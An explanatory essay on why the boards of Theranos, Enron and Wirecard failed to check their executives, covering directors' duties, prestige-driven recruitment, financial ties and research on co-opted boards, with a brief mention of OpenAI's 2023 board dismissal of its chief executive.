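# Why the boards of Theranos, Enron and Wirecard failed to check management, and what this means for frontier AI companies

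## What a board is for, and how the three companies collapsed

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Most shareholders never see inside the company, so they rely on the board to notice when executives run it badly or lie about how it is doing.

Outside directors, who do not work for the company, made up most or all of the board at Enron (a Texan energy company), Theranos (a Californian blood-testing start-up) and Wirecard (a German payments company). All three companies misled investors for years, and their boards did not stop them. These failures are also relevant to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In November 2023, the board of one such company, OpenAI, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman,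 but he was back in the job within days.

### Directors' powers and duties

After Enron went bankrupt, a US Senate subcommittee spent months investigating what the company's directors had done. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) begins by describing what a board normally does. An American board reviews strategy, selects and pays the senior executives, evaluates the outside auditor, oversees the financial statements and monitors the company's performance. It also approves the largest transactions and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive, but it does not manage the company itself.

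Serving on a board is part-time work. Enron's board normally met five times a year, for two days each time, and the full board sat together for only one or two hours of that. Directors told the Subcommittee that they spent between two hours and two days preparing for each meeting. A director therefore gave Enron perhaps ten to twenty days a year, not counting special meetings. Five committees handled most of the detail. The finance committee approved deals of $75 million or more, and the audit committee approved the accounts and dealt with the auditor, Arthur Andersen. Two others handled pay and the nomination of new directors, and an executive committee dealt with urgent business between meetings.

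All three companies collapsed over their numbers or their claims to investors. Directors share responsibility for the accounts with management and the auditors. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court held that the critical test is whether the statements as a whole "fairly present the financial position" of the company. A company can follow every accounting rule and still give readers a false picture, so directors have to judge the accounts as a whole as well as check that each entry is allowed.

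State law imposes duties on each director personally, and the two most important are care and loyalty. Care means diligence and prudence, such as reading the papers, attending meetings and asking about what does not make sense. A director who approves a billion-dollar deal without reading it fails in this duty. Loyalty means acting in good faith and putting the company's interest ahead of one's own, so a director who votes for a deal because it pays his consulting firm is disloyal even if he read it thoroughly. Courts often add a third duty, obedience, which means staying within the powers that the company's charter grants.

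But directors who take too little care seldom have to pay damages themselves. Most American states apply the business judgment rule, under which courts leave directors' good-faith decisions alone unless there is evidence of fraud, gross negligence or other misconduct. The rule is reasonable because almost any decision that lost money looks foolish afterwards, and few sensible people would join a board if every bad bet led to a lawsuit. Most states also let companies cover their directors' liabilities, and Enron, like most listed American companies, bought insurance that paid directors' legal costs. As a result, a director can be trusting and incurious for years, fall well short of the duty of care as a layman would read it, and never owe any money.

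### One board or two

American companies have a single board of executives and outsiders, and the chief executive may chair it. The person the board is supposed to judge can therefore also run its meetings. Kenneth Lay chaired Enron's board from 1986 to 2002 and was chief executive for most of that time. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded Theranos, was both its chief executive and its chairwoman.

German law forbids this. The Stock Corporation Act splits the work between two bodies, and nobody may sit on both. The management board (*Vorstand*) runs the company. The supervisory board (*Aufsichtsrat*) appoints the management board's members for terms of up to five years, sets their pay, can dismiss them for good cause, and examines the annual accounts. Shareholders elect the supervisory board, though in larger companies employees elect part of it. The supervisory board cannot give orders about daily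 business, but it can require its consent for certain kinds of transaction.

On paper, this is the stricter design. The law required Wirecard to separate the chair from the chief executive and to keep executives off its supervisory board. People who look at Enron or Theranos often conclude that separating the two roles would have helped. The drawback of the split is that supervisory board members are one step further from the business than American directors, and they learn about it mainly from reports that the management board writes for them.

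### The three collapses

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, with more than 20,000 employees and reported revenue of over $100 billion. Its energy-trading business needed large credit lines to settle contracts at the end of each day, so the company depended on its credit rating. It protected that rating by moving assets and debt into affiliates that did not appear in its accounts. By October 2000 these affiliates held about $27 billion of its $60 billion in assets. A year later the press began to report on these dealings, including partnerships run by Enron's finance chief. Enron cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion to correct an accounting error. In November a rescue merger with a rival, Dynegy, failed, and the rating agencies downgraded Enron to below investment grade. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The following April it told regulators that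 it might have to write down its assets by as much as $24 billion.

Theranos claimed that it could test for conditions such as cancer and diabetes from a few drops of blood. It raised $945 million, according to *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* (Duffy and Gold, 2026). Investors at one point valued it at $9 billion. On 15 October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation that questioned whether the tests were reliable. Theranos called the article "factually and scientifically erroneous" and kept operating for almost three more years. In 2018 prosecutors charged Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, with fraud, and Theranos dissolved that September.

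Wirecard processed electronic payments and joined the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty leading listed companies, in September 2018. The most detailed timeline of its last years is in *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a review by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, of how the German authorities handled the case. On 16 June 2020 the auditor, EY, told Wirecard that confirmations for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts were forged. Two days later Wirecard postponed its annual accounts, citing signs of "spurious balances". On 22 June the management board admitted that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June the company filed for insolvency. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

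In each case journalists publicly raised the alarm before the board acted. *Fortune* questioned Enron's opaque accounts in March 2001, nine months before the bankruptcy, and the *Financial Times* began publishing doubts about Wirecard in 2015. Wirecard's two boards commissioned a special audit from the accounting firm KPMG only in October 2019, six days after another *Financial Times* article.

To detect the deception, directors would have had to look for something different at each company. Enron owned real pipelines and power plants, and much of the damage came from transactions its directors had approved. A Theranos director would have had to find out whether the company's machine worked. At Wirecard, the decisive question was simply whether a bank account had money in it.

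### Where the criminal cases stand

The Enron cases are over. In 2006 a Houston jury convicted Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, who had been chief executive for part of 2001. Lay died before sentencing, and the judge vacated his conviction. Skilling left custody in 2019. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to six years in prison.

Holmes is still in prison. A jury found her guilty in 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, and she began her sentence in May 2023. In 2025 an appeals court upheld her conviction and Balwani's, along with an order that they repay $452 million to victims. In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila cut a year from her original term of eleven years and three months, following a change in the federal sentencing guidelines, and wrote that the cut "does not diminish the enormity of Holmes's crimes", as Hindustan Times' *Theranos founder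 Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house* reports. She should move to a halfway house in Texas in August 2027, with release due in February 2030, according to Faheid (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*. She has also asked President Trump to commute her sentence, and the Justice Department still listed that request as pending in September 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea*.

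The Wirecard trial has no verdict yet. It opened in Munich on 8 December 2022, and prosecutors accuse Markus Braun, the former chief executive, and two other former managers of false accounting, organised fraud, market manipulation and breach of trust. They put the damage at €3 billion. In early December 2026, the German news agency dpa reported that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the date could slip again. If the judges convict Braun, his lawyer intends to appeal, according to Söller, in *Wirecard-Prozess*.

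Braun, in custody since July 2020, denies the charges. He does not dispute that there was large-scale fraud at Wirecard, as dpa-AFX's *Terminprobleme* (2026) notes, but says he knew nothing of it. On his account, the company's business with partner firms in Asia was real, and a group around Jan Marsalek, a fellow member of the management board who fled in 2020, siphoned off the proceeds. In September 2026 the judges called this theory speculation, and the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that nothing had emerged to suggest the partner business ever existed, according to dpa's *Wirecard-Prozess*. One co-defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai operation, has confessed and incriminated Braun. The other, the former chief accountant Stephan von Erffa, denies taking part and turned down a deal that would have capped his sentence at six to eight years in return for a confession.

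The verdict makes little difference to how the supervisory board should be judged, because the accounts were false either way. The board failed to notice either that Braun, the chief executive, was inventing revenue, as the prosecutors claim, or that other managers were stealing it without his knowledge, as he claims. Every defendant in these trials was an executive or an employee, and none was an outside director.

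### The three boards compared

In October 2015, the twelve members of the Theranos board included two former secretaries of state, a former secretary of defence, two former senators, a retired admiral and a retired Marine general. Reingold (2015) argued in *Theranos' board*, written on the day the *Journal* investigation appeared, that the company had chosen them for their government connections and that they were the wrong board for a business of its size. Six directors had no medical or technological background, and their average age was 80. No director had formal expertise in accounting or auditing. Theranos answered that its board included a nationally known physician and an epidemiologist who had led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that it had a separate medical advisory board. This was true, but the epidemiologist was 79 and retired, and the physician, Bill Frist,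 was a surgeon better known as a former senator.

| | Enron (2001) | Theranos (October 2015) | Wirecard (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 | 12, two of them executives | 6 on the supervisory board |
| Best-known members | Robert Jaedicke, former dean of Stanford's business school; Wendy Gramm, former head of the US futures regulator; Lord Wakeham, former British cabinet minister | Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry, James Mattis | Thomas Eichelmann, former finance chief of the German stock exchange operator; Wulf Matthias, a banker |
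| Relevant expertise | Strong in accounting, derivatives and structured finance | One licensed doctor and one retired epidemiologist; none in accounting or auditing | Banking, payments and technology |
| Who held the votes | Dispersed shareholders | Holmes, through shares with extra votes | Mostly dispersed shareholders; Braun was the largest, with about 7 percent |

Neither fame nor missing expertise can be the common cause of the three boards' failures. The usual word for such boards, "prestigious," fits Theranos best, Enron partly and Wirecard hardly at all. Enron's directors were eminent in business and academia, but few people outside those circles would have known their names. Wirecard's overseers were nominally independent and mostly obscure. As for expertise, the Senate Subcommittee found that Enron's directors had considerable knowledge of accounting and structured finance, and a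 former accounting professor chaired the audit committee.

Enron does not fit the older picture of a fraud-prone company. In 1999 a study for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, an American body concerned with fraudulent accounting, examined 200 listed companies involved in financial-statement fraud. It found boards dominated by insiders, with weak audit committees that rarely met. Enron's board had a large majority of outsiders and a qualified audit committee, but the company went bankrupt in 2001.

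Theranos also differed from Enron and Wirecard in that Holmes had voting control. She could elect and remove directors alone, so she could have removed a director who wanted to dismiss her before the board acted. The boards of Enron and Wirecard had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder had enough votes to stop them.

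## How directors were chosen for their reputation

Holmes gained voting control of Theranos in early 2014, when its board and shareholders approved a special class of shares for her, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), the American securities regulator's lawsuit against her and the company. By then she had spent more than two years recruiting famous directors, most of them through one man.

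### How Theranos found its directors

In its early years Theranos had a board like those of many start-ups. The chairman, Don Lucas, was a venture capitalist. He introduced Holmes to his nephew Chris, whose own firm invested more than $6 million, according to KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. In 2008 the directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked them out of it, according to Wilson's *Theranos and the Tale of the Disappearing Board of Directors*.

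In July 2011 Holmes, then 27, was introduced to George Shultz, then 90, at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Shultz had held four cabinet-level posts, run the engineering company Bechtel as president, and sat on the board of the drug company Gilead Sciences, so he knew business and at least a little about medicine. Their planned ten-minute conversation lasted two and a half hours. Shultz told Parloff (2014), in *A singular board at Theranos*, that he was struck by her "purity of motivation" and by what her technology could mean for health care. He joined the board that month, and Holmes said three years later that they had seen each other at least once a week since.

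Shultz then introduced his acquaintances to the company, and by June 2014 they made up nearly all the other outside directors: William Perry, Henry Kissinger, Sam Nunn, Bill Frist, Gary Roughead, James Mattis, Dick Kovacevich and Riley Bechtel. Bechtel had been chief executive of the company where Shultz was once president.

Mattis had helped Theranos before he joined its board. In 2012, while he was still a general overseeing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, he pushed for battlefield tests of its device, according to leaked emails described in Gizmodo's *Wait and Bleed*. Holmes complained to him that a compliance official had passed "misinformation" about the company to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Mattis asked military officials how to get past this new obstacle. A year later he retired from the Marines and joined the board. Holmes therefore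 already knew, when he became one of her overseers, that he would side with her in a dispute with a regulator.

### The twelve members in October 2015

When the *Wall Street Journal* published its investigation, the board consisted of Holmes, Balwani and ten outside directors.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Theranos executives | Elizabeth Holmes, Ramesh Balwani |
| Former cabinet secretaries | George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry |
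| Former senators | Sam Nunn; Bill Frist, who is also a heart-transplant surgeon |
| Retired military officers | Admiral Gary Roughead, General James Mattis |
| Former chief executives | Dick Kovacevich of the bank Wells Fargo, Riley Bechtel of Bechtel Group |
| Public health | William Foege, epidemiologist and former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |

Frist and Foege had substantial scientific or health care experience, though critics of the company often claim that nobody on this board knew anything about medicine. Wilson, a compliance officer at a university hospital system, wrongly writes that no member had such experience. In its reply to Reingold, the company also counted "a renowned engineer" among its directors, presumably Perry, who had founded an electronics company before he entered government.

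A narrower but valid criticism is that none of the ten outside directors had made a career in laboratory testing, the service Theranos sold. Even so, two of them, a surgeon and an epidemiologist, knew enough to ask for the basic evidence. Without understanding the machine, they could have requested a comparison of Theranos's results with a conventional laboratory's results on blood from the same patients.

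### The board of counselors

On 28 October 2015, two weeks after the *Journal* investigation, Theranos said it had cut its board from twelve members to five (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology*). Holmes, Balwani, Bechtel and Mattis stayed. The fifth member was David Boies, the company's outside lawyer. Kissinger, Shultz, Perry, Nunn, Frist, Foege and Kovacevich moved to a "board of counselors", which advised Holmes and had no authority over her.

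According to Entrepreneur, Theranos said it had made the change in July, well before the bad press. That seems inconsistent with the company's reply to Reingold on 15 October, which still presented Foege and Frist as directors. Perhaps the directors agreed on the plan in July and carried it out later.

After weeks of complaints that its board lacked medical knowledge, Theranos cut the board from 12 directors to five, removing Frist and Foege and leaving no director with medical training. The two became founding members of a new medical board, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Theranos trims board of directors from 12 to 5*. Holmes could still ask for their opinion, but they no longer sat on the body that could dismiss her as chief executive. In 2016 the company partly reversed the change by bringing Foege and Kovacevich back as directors, according to PharmaLive's *Theranos Announces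 Expansion of Board of Directors and New Organizational Structure*.

The board of counselors lasted little more than a year. In December 2016, two months after Theranos said it would close its laboratories, it announced that Kissinger, Shultz, Frist, Nunn and Perry would step down on 1 January 2017. Bechtel left the board of directors immediately, citing his health, as Entrepreneur's *Theranos Is Getting Rid of High-Profile Board Members* reports.

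### Why a start-up wants famous directors

A young company has no long record of profits, and outsiders cannot easily inspect its technology. Good and bad companies make the same promises, so investors look for what economists call a signal, something that a bad company would find hard to copy.

Investors may treat a famous director as evidence that a company is sound. An investor might reason that a former secretary of state, who has spent decades building a reputation and can choose among many invitations, would not risk his name on a company without examining it first. If the technology did not work, he would find out and decline, so if he has joined, it probably works. She can then rely on his examination instead of doing her own.

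A director's name on the board list is evidence about the product only if he has examined it, or would be likely to find out and resign if something were wrong. If he joins because he likes the founder, a company with a broken product can recruit him as easily as one with a working product.

In *Influencing Initial Public Offering Investors with Prestige* (2003), S. Trevis Certo argued that investors treat a prestigious board as a sign that a newly listed company is legitimate, which should make them more willing to buy its shares. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The article does not test this theory on data. Certo, Daily and Dalton had explained in *Signaling Firm Value through Board Structure* (2001) why researchers studied IPOs. Decades of work had found no systematic relationship between a company's board and its performance,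 and they thought one might appear at the IPO, when outsiders know least about the company.

Companies behave as if prestige is valuable. *Puttin' on the ritz* examined the prestigious people and firms that 242 software companies signed up in the year before going public. Much of this hiring followed a snowball pattern, in which companies that already had prestigious affiliates attracted more. The study also found strong evidence of what it calls dressing up, in which companies short of prestige hurried to acquire some as the listing approached. If a company can add respected names just before listing, investors learn less from seeing them there.

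Chief executives also have a reason to hesitate over recruiting eminent directors, who might challenge them. *Shoot for the stars?* followed 210 companies for five years after they went public between 2001 and 2004, and found that prestigious chief executives and prestigious sitting directors viewed recruiting more prestigious directors differently, depending on how much power or status they stood to lose. Holmes seems to have avoided this problem with Kissinger, whose authority came from diplomacy, and Roughead, whose authority came from the navy. They impressed outsiders as much as eminent laboratory scientists would have, and probably more, but were far less likely to tell her that her assay chemistry was wrong.

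### Why the signal failed at Theranos

Most of the ten outside directors' endorsements traced back to Shultz, although they looked independent. Shultz had formed his view of Holmes largely by talking with her. Each person who joined after him could reasonably assume he had done the checking, and each new name made the next person more comfortable. A group can become very confident this way even if no member has examined the product.

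Sworn testimony supports this reading for at least two of them. In 2017 depositions for an investor's lawsuit, Shultz and Roughead both acknowledged that they had not confronted Holmes about the allegation that Theranos used ordinary commercial machines for many tests. They had believed her claims. Bloomberg (2017) reported that Shultz said, "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me." Both men had thought Theranos ran all its tests on its own technology, and as of March 2017 the company had still not commissioned an outside investigation, according to Axios (2017).

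The directors were probably sincere. Kissinger put $3 million of his own money into Theranos, and Fortune (2018) lists Riley Bechtel, with $6.2 million, among the investors who lost money. They are unlikely to have invested if they suspected fraud. But outside investors needed directors who had checked the company's claims, not just directors who believed them.

### What investors and partners relied on

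*Unsealed Investor Suit Alleges Specific Lies by Theranos* (Parloff, 2016) reports that Partner Fund Management, a San Francisco investment firm, put $96.1 million into Theranos in February 2014 after two months of research. Emails disclosed at the trial of Holmes in 2021 show that the board impressed the firm. One employee replied "Wowsy" on seeing the list of directors, according to Courthouse News.

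PFM also looked beyond the list. Brian Grossman, who led the investment, drew up questions in seven categories. He took the test himself at a Walgreens pharmacy and was troubled when the staff drew blood from a vein instead of pricking his finger. Balwani told him this was an anomaly. When Grossman asked to speak to Walgreens, Balwani talked him out of it. Grossman could not get access to the insurer UnitedHealth either. PFM invested even though Grossman, by his own testimony, had to rely on Theranos for all his information.

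The famous names may have made those refusals easier to accept, but Grossman also took advice from Channing Robertson, a Stanford professor, and had heard specific false claims about revenue and technology. The emails do not show how much the board influenced him.

Theranos falsely told Grossman to expect $260 million in revenue from military contracts. According to the SEC, it earned about $300,000 from three contracts with the Defense Department, and the military never used its devices on the battlefield. The board included a former secretary of defence, an admiral and a Marine general, so an investor might reasonably have assumed that these directors would know if the claim were untrue.

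Kissinger had a more direct effect on fundraising than Shultz or Roughead. BloombergQuint's *Holmes Met Ultra-Rich Backers Through Kissinger’s Lawyer* reports from the testimony of Daniel Mosley, Kissinger's estate lawyer, that Kissinger described Theranos to him as "revolutionary" and asked him to look into it. Mosley read the shareholder agreements, the news stories and everything Holmes sent him, then wrote Kissinger a memo praising the company's prospects. But much of that material was false, including drug company endorsements that Theranos had fabricated and revenue projections that other witnesses described as massively overstated.

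The memo then became a way to attract other investors. In September 2014 Mosley asked Holmes whether he could share it, and mentioned that Kissinger had suggested some families he had known for a long time as possible investors. Mosley introduced her to three families who were his clients: the Waltons, heirs to the founder of Walmart, who invested $150 million, and the Cox and DeVos families, who invested $100 million each. In all, his clients and acquaintances invested $403 million, according to KVIA, more than half of the $700 million that Theranos raised from late 2013 to 2015. Mosley himself invested almost $6 million.

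The families trusted Mosley, who had relied on documents from Holmes. Kissinger's request for a second opinion was sensible, but an estate lawyer reading company documents could not give him an independent one. He needed someone to test the machine, or at least to call the drug companies whose logos were on the reports.

Other evidence limits how much of investors' trust in Theranos the board can explain. Lisa Peterson, who helped vet the DeVos investment, testified that her firm relied on its understanding that large drug companies had validated the technology and that the military was using it, according to The Almanac. The SEC describes the binder that Theranos typically sent to investors: a letter from Holmes, a slide presentation, reports supposedly from drug companies, financial projections, and press articles. It does not mention profiles of the directors. Investors could still have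 read about them in the press. In June 2014 Parloff wrote in *Fortune* that Theranos had perhaps the most illustrious board in American corporate history, at least in terms of public service. Two years later he counted himself among the journalists whom critics had mocked as gullible.

Theranos's big retail partners signed up too early for the board to have persuaded them. Walgreens agreed to offer Theranos tests in July 2010 and a national grocery chain followed in September, almost a year before Shultz met Holmes. Prosecutors said Holmes had given Walgreens reports from the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough that she described as independent due diligence, according to Fortune (2021). Shultz was on the board by the end of 2013, when Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million fee early, but the SEC attributes that decision to Walgreens's false belief about which machines Theranos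 used.

The board's best-documented contribution to the fraud is that one director introduced the company to several very rich families. The directors' names probably also served as a signal to investors, given how investors reacted to them, but that effect is much harder to measure.

### How a successful chief executive gets a trusting board

Holmes ran Theranos from the beginning, so every director joined while she was in charge. Chief executives at many other companies also influence who joins the board, which raises the question of why any board oversees its chief executive properly.

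*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the choice of directors as a negotiation between the chief executive and the existing board. At first nobody knows how able the chief executive is, and the directors revise their estimate when the company reports its results. They dismiss him if he now looks worse than a likely successor. Otherwise they want to keep him, which gives him leverage when the two sides negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies on the board. He prefers directors who will not monitor him closely, because close monitoring could lead to his dismissal. He gets more of these directors when his record looks better.

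A simplified example shows why directors might agree to this. Suppose a successor would be worth 0 to the company on average, and the directors estimate that the current chief executive is worth 2. A thorough investigation would change their estimate to 5 or −1, with equal probability. If they don't investigate, they keep him and expect 2. If they do, they keep him if the estimate rises to 5 and replace him if it falls to −1, so they expect the average of 5 and 0, which is 2.5, or 0.5 more than without the investigation.

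If the board instead rates him at 4, the same investigation would change that rating to either 7 or 1. The board would keep him either way, so the investigation has no value. A board that already rates someone highly therefore expects to lose little by not investigating him further.

The model is about honest uncertainty over a chief executive's talent, but it also applies to fraud. Directors judge a chief executive by the results they see, so one who fakes good results looks more valuable and gets a more trusting board, which is then less likely to discover the fakery. Theranos roughly fits this pattern. The directors nearly replaced Holmes in 2008, when she had little to show. A few years later, investors valued the company in the billions, and her directors did not think to question her. Once she had voting control, she no longer needed to bargain with them.

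The model also helps explain why it is hard to show that good boards improve companies. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of the research, reported that a board's composition is unrelated to the company's performance, though it is related to specific decisions such as replacing the chief executive. If success earns a chief executive a friendlier board, successful companies will tend to have friendly boards, and those boards will look harmless in a simple comparison even when they are not.

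In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999), Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack examined some 340 of the largest American companies in the mid-1990s. They counted a chief executive as involved if he sat on the nominating committee or if the company had none. Companies where the chief executive was involved appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with business ties to the company. When they did appoint an independent director, their share price reacted less favourably than at other companies. Investors apparently doubted that someone the chief executive had helped to pick would do much to check him. The study cannot rule out that powerful chief executives caused both the weak committees and the friendly appointments, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model would predict.

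In *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy studied stock analysts who later became independent directors of companies they had covered. Analysts publish recommendations to buy or sell, so there is a record of what these directors thought of the companies before joining them. The future directors had rated the companies that appointed them "buy" or "strong buy" in 82 percent of their recommendations, compared with about 57 percent for other analysts. They were also worse analysts than their peers, so superior insight is not a good explanation for their optimism. The companies that appointed them were more likely to have managers on the nominating committee.

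Analysts are a small minority of directors, and some of the gap has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks a company is badly run may well turn down a seat on its board. But the effect on oversight is similar whether the company screens out sceptics or they stay away. Mattis's recruitment looks similar, since he had championed Theranos inside the military before he joined its board.

Since Enron's collapse, American stock exchanges have generally required independent directors to select or recommend new board members. This weakens the chief executive's influence, but he can still suggest candidates, and shareholders almost always elect the people the company proposes. Theranos never listed its shares, so the rule did not apply to it.

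### The case for well-known directors

Companies can have good reasons to appoint famous people to their boards. Holmes told Parloff she had realised in 2011 that changing how Americans get health care would require the help of great strategists. Her choices made some sense for that purpose, because the company needed decisions from federal regulators and wanted the armed forces as a customer, and former senators and generals understand how such institutions work. Kovacevich had run one of the country's largest banks. Outside directors are there to advise as well as oversee, and a chief executive in her twenties with no earlier career could use advice.

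However, being able to make introductions does not qualify a director to judge a company's technology. Kissinger could introduce Theranos to rich families whether or not its machine worked. Theranos could have kept its statesmen and still had a functioning board if a few directors with laboratory experience had tested the company's claims first and reported to the others. Even Frist and Foege might have been enough if the board had given them that task and the access to do it.

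Defenders of prestigious boards also argue that famous directors will be careful because they have a name to lose. This is more plausible for a 50-year-old executive who hopes to sit on other boards for another twenty years than for men as old as Shultz and Kissinger, whose reputations rested on wars and treaties from decades ago. A scandal may also do little harm to a director's reputation. In December 2016, more than a year after the *Journal* exposed Theranos, the company announced that its counselors would retire and that Mattis would remain a director. On the same day, President-elect Donald Trump nominated him as secretary of defence.

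## Why formal independence was not enough

Unlike Theranos, Enron was listed in New York, and 13 of its 15 directors in 2001 came from outside the company. Investors usually regard such a majority as protection. Roughly, directors count as independent if they do not work for the company, have no close relatives among its executives and do no material business with it. But directors who pass such a test can still depend on the executives for consulting fees, donations to the institutions they run, or their well-paid seats on the board.

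### Enron's payments to its directors

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed eight current and former Enron directors who had financial ties to the company beyond their board pay.

| Director | Committee posts in 2001 | Tie to Enron |
|---|---|---|
| John Urquhart | None | Consultant since 1991; $493,914 in fees in 2000 |
| Lord Wakeham | Chaired nominating; sat on audit | Consultant since 1996 at $6,000 a month; $72,000 in 2000 |
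| Herbert Winokur | Chaired finance; sat on executive | Director of National Tank Company, which sold Enron subsidiaries about $2.6 million of oilfield equipment and services from 1997 to 2000 |
| Charles LeMaistre | Chaired compensation; sat on executive | Former president of the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, which received nearly $600,000 from Enron and Kenneth Lay in five years, and a $1.5 million pledge from Enron's foundation in 1993 |
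| John Mendelsohn | Audit, nominating | LeMaistre's successor at the same cancer centre |
| Wendy Gramm | Audit, nominating | Worked at the Mercatus Center of George Mason University; Enron and Lay's foundation gave the two more than $50,000 from 1996 |
| Robert Belfer | Executive, finance | Ran Belco Oil and Gas, which had hedging contracts with Enron worth tens of millions of dollars and bought an Enron affiliate in 1997 |
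| Charls Walker | Left the board in 1999 | Part-owner of two firms that Enron paid more than $70,000 for lobbying and tax advice in 1993–94; chaired a lobbying group to which Enron gave up to $50,000 a year |

The committee lists for 2001 name 15 directors, 13 of them outside directors, and six of those 13 had such ties. The Subcommittee's statement that the ties affected a majority of the outside directors is true only if one includes Walker and Urquhart, who were not on the lists. The six on the lists still chaired three of the board's five committees, and Wakeham, Gramm and Mendelsohn filled half the seats on the audit committee and three of the four on the nominating committee.

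Some of these ties probably influenced directors much more than others. Urquhart's fees would have been a good salary for a full-time executive, and he could lose them whenever management stopped wanting his advice. By contrast, National Tank's sales to Enron had fallen by almost two-thirds in three years, and Winokur was only on its board. The gifts to Gramm's employer were small. The donations to the cancer centre are harder to judge. About $120,000 a year is little money for a large hospital, but its president has to raise funds and would not want to offend a generous local donor.

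Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, testified to the Subcommittee that a director who accepts consulting fees may keep quiet for fear of losing them. He added that a director who helps develop management's plans starts to feel like part of the team, and may then take what the executives tell him at face value. Robert Campbell, a former chief executive of the oil company Sunoco, thought consulting contracts with directors were wrong, because a company already pays its directors to be available for advice.

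There is no evidence that any of these ties changed a particular vote. Executive committee chair John Duncan and audit committee chair Robert Jaedicke are not on the Subcommittee's list. Yet Enron's directors could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone dissented, so directors with and without ties nearly always voted the same way. The ties may have made the board more trusting, but they cannot fully explain why it failed to check management.

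### Pay for serving on the board

Independence tests ignore what a company pays its directors for serving on the board. Enron valued this pay at about $350,000 per director in 2000, while the average at the 200 largest American companies was $138,747. A director who worked ten to twenty days a year earned between $17,500 and $35,000 a day. Duncan and Jaedicke also received this director pay, which was nearly five times Wakeham's consulting fee.

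The company might not renominate a director who falls out with management, and he would then lose his pay as well as his seat. Losing the pay probably mattered little to Belfer, who had his own oil company, but for a professor, $350,000 may well have been more than his salary.

Much of the directors' pay came as stock and stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). Companies pay directors this way so that they gain when shareholders do. But when the price falls, option holders don't lose in the same way as shareholders. Suppose a director has the right to buy at $60. If the share price rises to $80, he makes $20 a share. If it falls to $10, he doesn't use the option and has lost no money of his own. Elson and the two other experts who testified with him therefore recommended that companies pay directors in shares rather than options.

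Owning shares would have removed this imbalance but left another problem. A director who owns stock in a company that inflates its profits loses money on the day he exposes the fraud. He is better off in the long run if he stops it early, but this gives him a reason to act only if he knows there is a fraud. If he just has an uneasy feeling about the accounts, his shares give him a reason not to look further.

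### David Boies as lawyer and director

When Theranos cut its board to five in October 2015, one of the five was David Boies, whose law firm represented the company. American law allows a company's lawyer to sit on its board, and this may help the board learn of legal risks early. But the two jobs conflict when someone accuses the company of wrongdoing. If an employee says the blood tests are unreliable, a lawyer's job is to defend the company against the claim, while a director should want to find out whether it is true.

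Boies was supposed to judge Holmes as a director while taking instructions from her as a lawyer. If the board had reviewed how Theranos responded to its critics, he would also have had to judge his own firm's advice. John Carreyrou, who reported the *Wall Street Journal* investigation, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Boies's firm had accepted Theranos shares as payment in an earlier patent case. If so, the firm stood to lose both a client and an investment if the company failed.

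Boies, Holmes and Balwani were a majority of Theranos's five-member board, and all three earned money from the company by doing what Holmes wanted. Boies counted as an outside director because he was not an employee, so the company's announcement showed three outsiders and two executives. Holmes could replace directors whenever she liked, so a more independent director in Boies's seat could not have removed her. That director could have asked for proof that the machine worked, and resigned publicly if he did not get it.

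### Co-option

A chief executive can also gain influence over a board by staying in the job while its membership changes. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors who joined after the chief executive took office "co-opted". They had a say from him in their appointment, while the directors who were there before him may have chosen him and can more easily admit that the choice was a mistake. The measure is a simple fraction:

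**Co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors**

Co-option, the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive, averaged 0.47 across some 1,500 of the larger listed American companies between 1996 and 2010. About 69 percent of directors were independent by the usual definition, but roughly half of those had joined under the current chief executive. Co-option rose the longer a chief executive stayed, while the share of independent directors hardly changed, so an investor who looked only at independence would not have noticed the shift.

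Boards normally become more likely to dismiss the chief executive when the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was much weaker on co-opted boards, where more of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office. They estimated the link at −1.33 for a company with average co-option, −0.48 where about 79 percent of directors were co-opted (one standard deviation above average), and −0.09 where all were, with more negative numbers meaning a stronger link. Their estimates also imply that a chief executive with a fully co-opted board earned about 25 percent more than one with no co-opted directors, other things being equal. The share of independent directors made no clear difference to dismissals, but the share who were both independent and appointed before the chief executive did make a difference. One weakness is that the study counted every departure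 before the age of 60 as a dismissal, because companies rarely admit to firing anyone.

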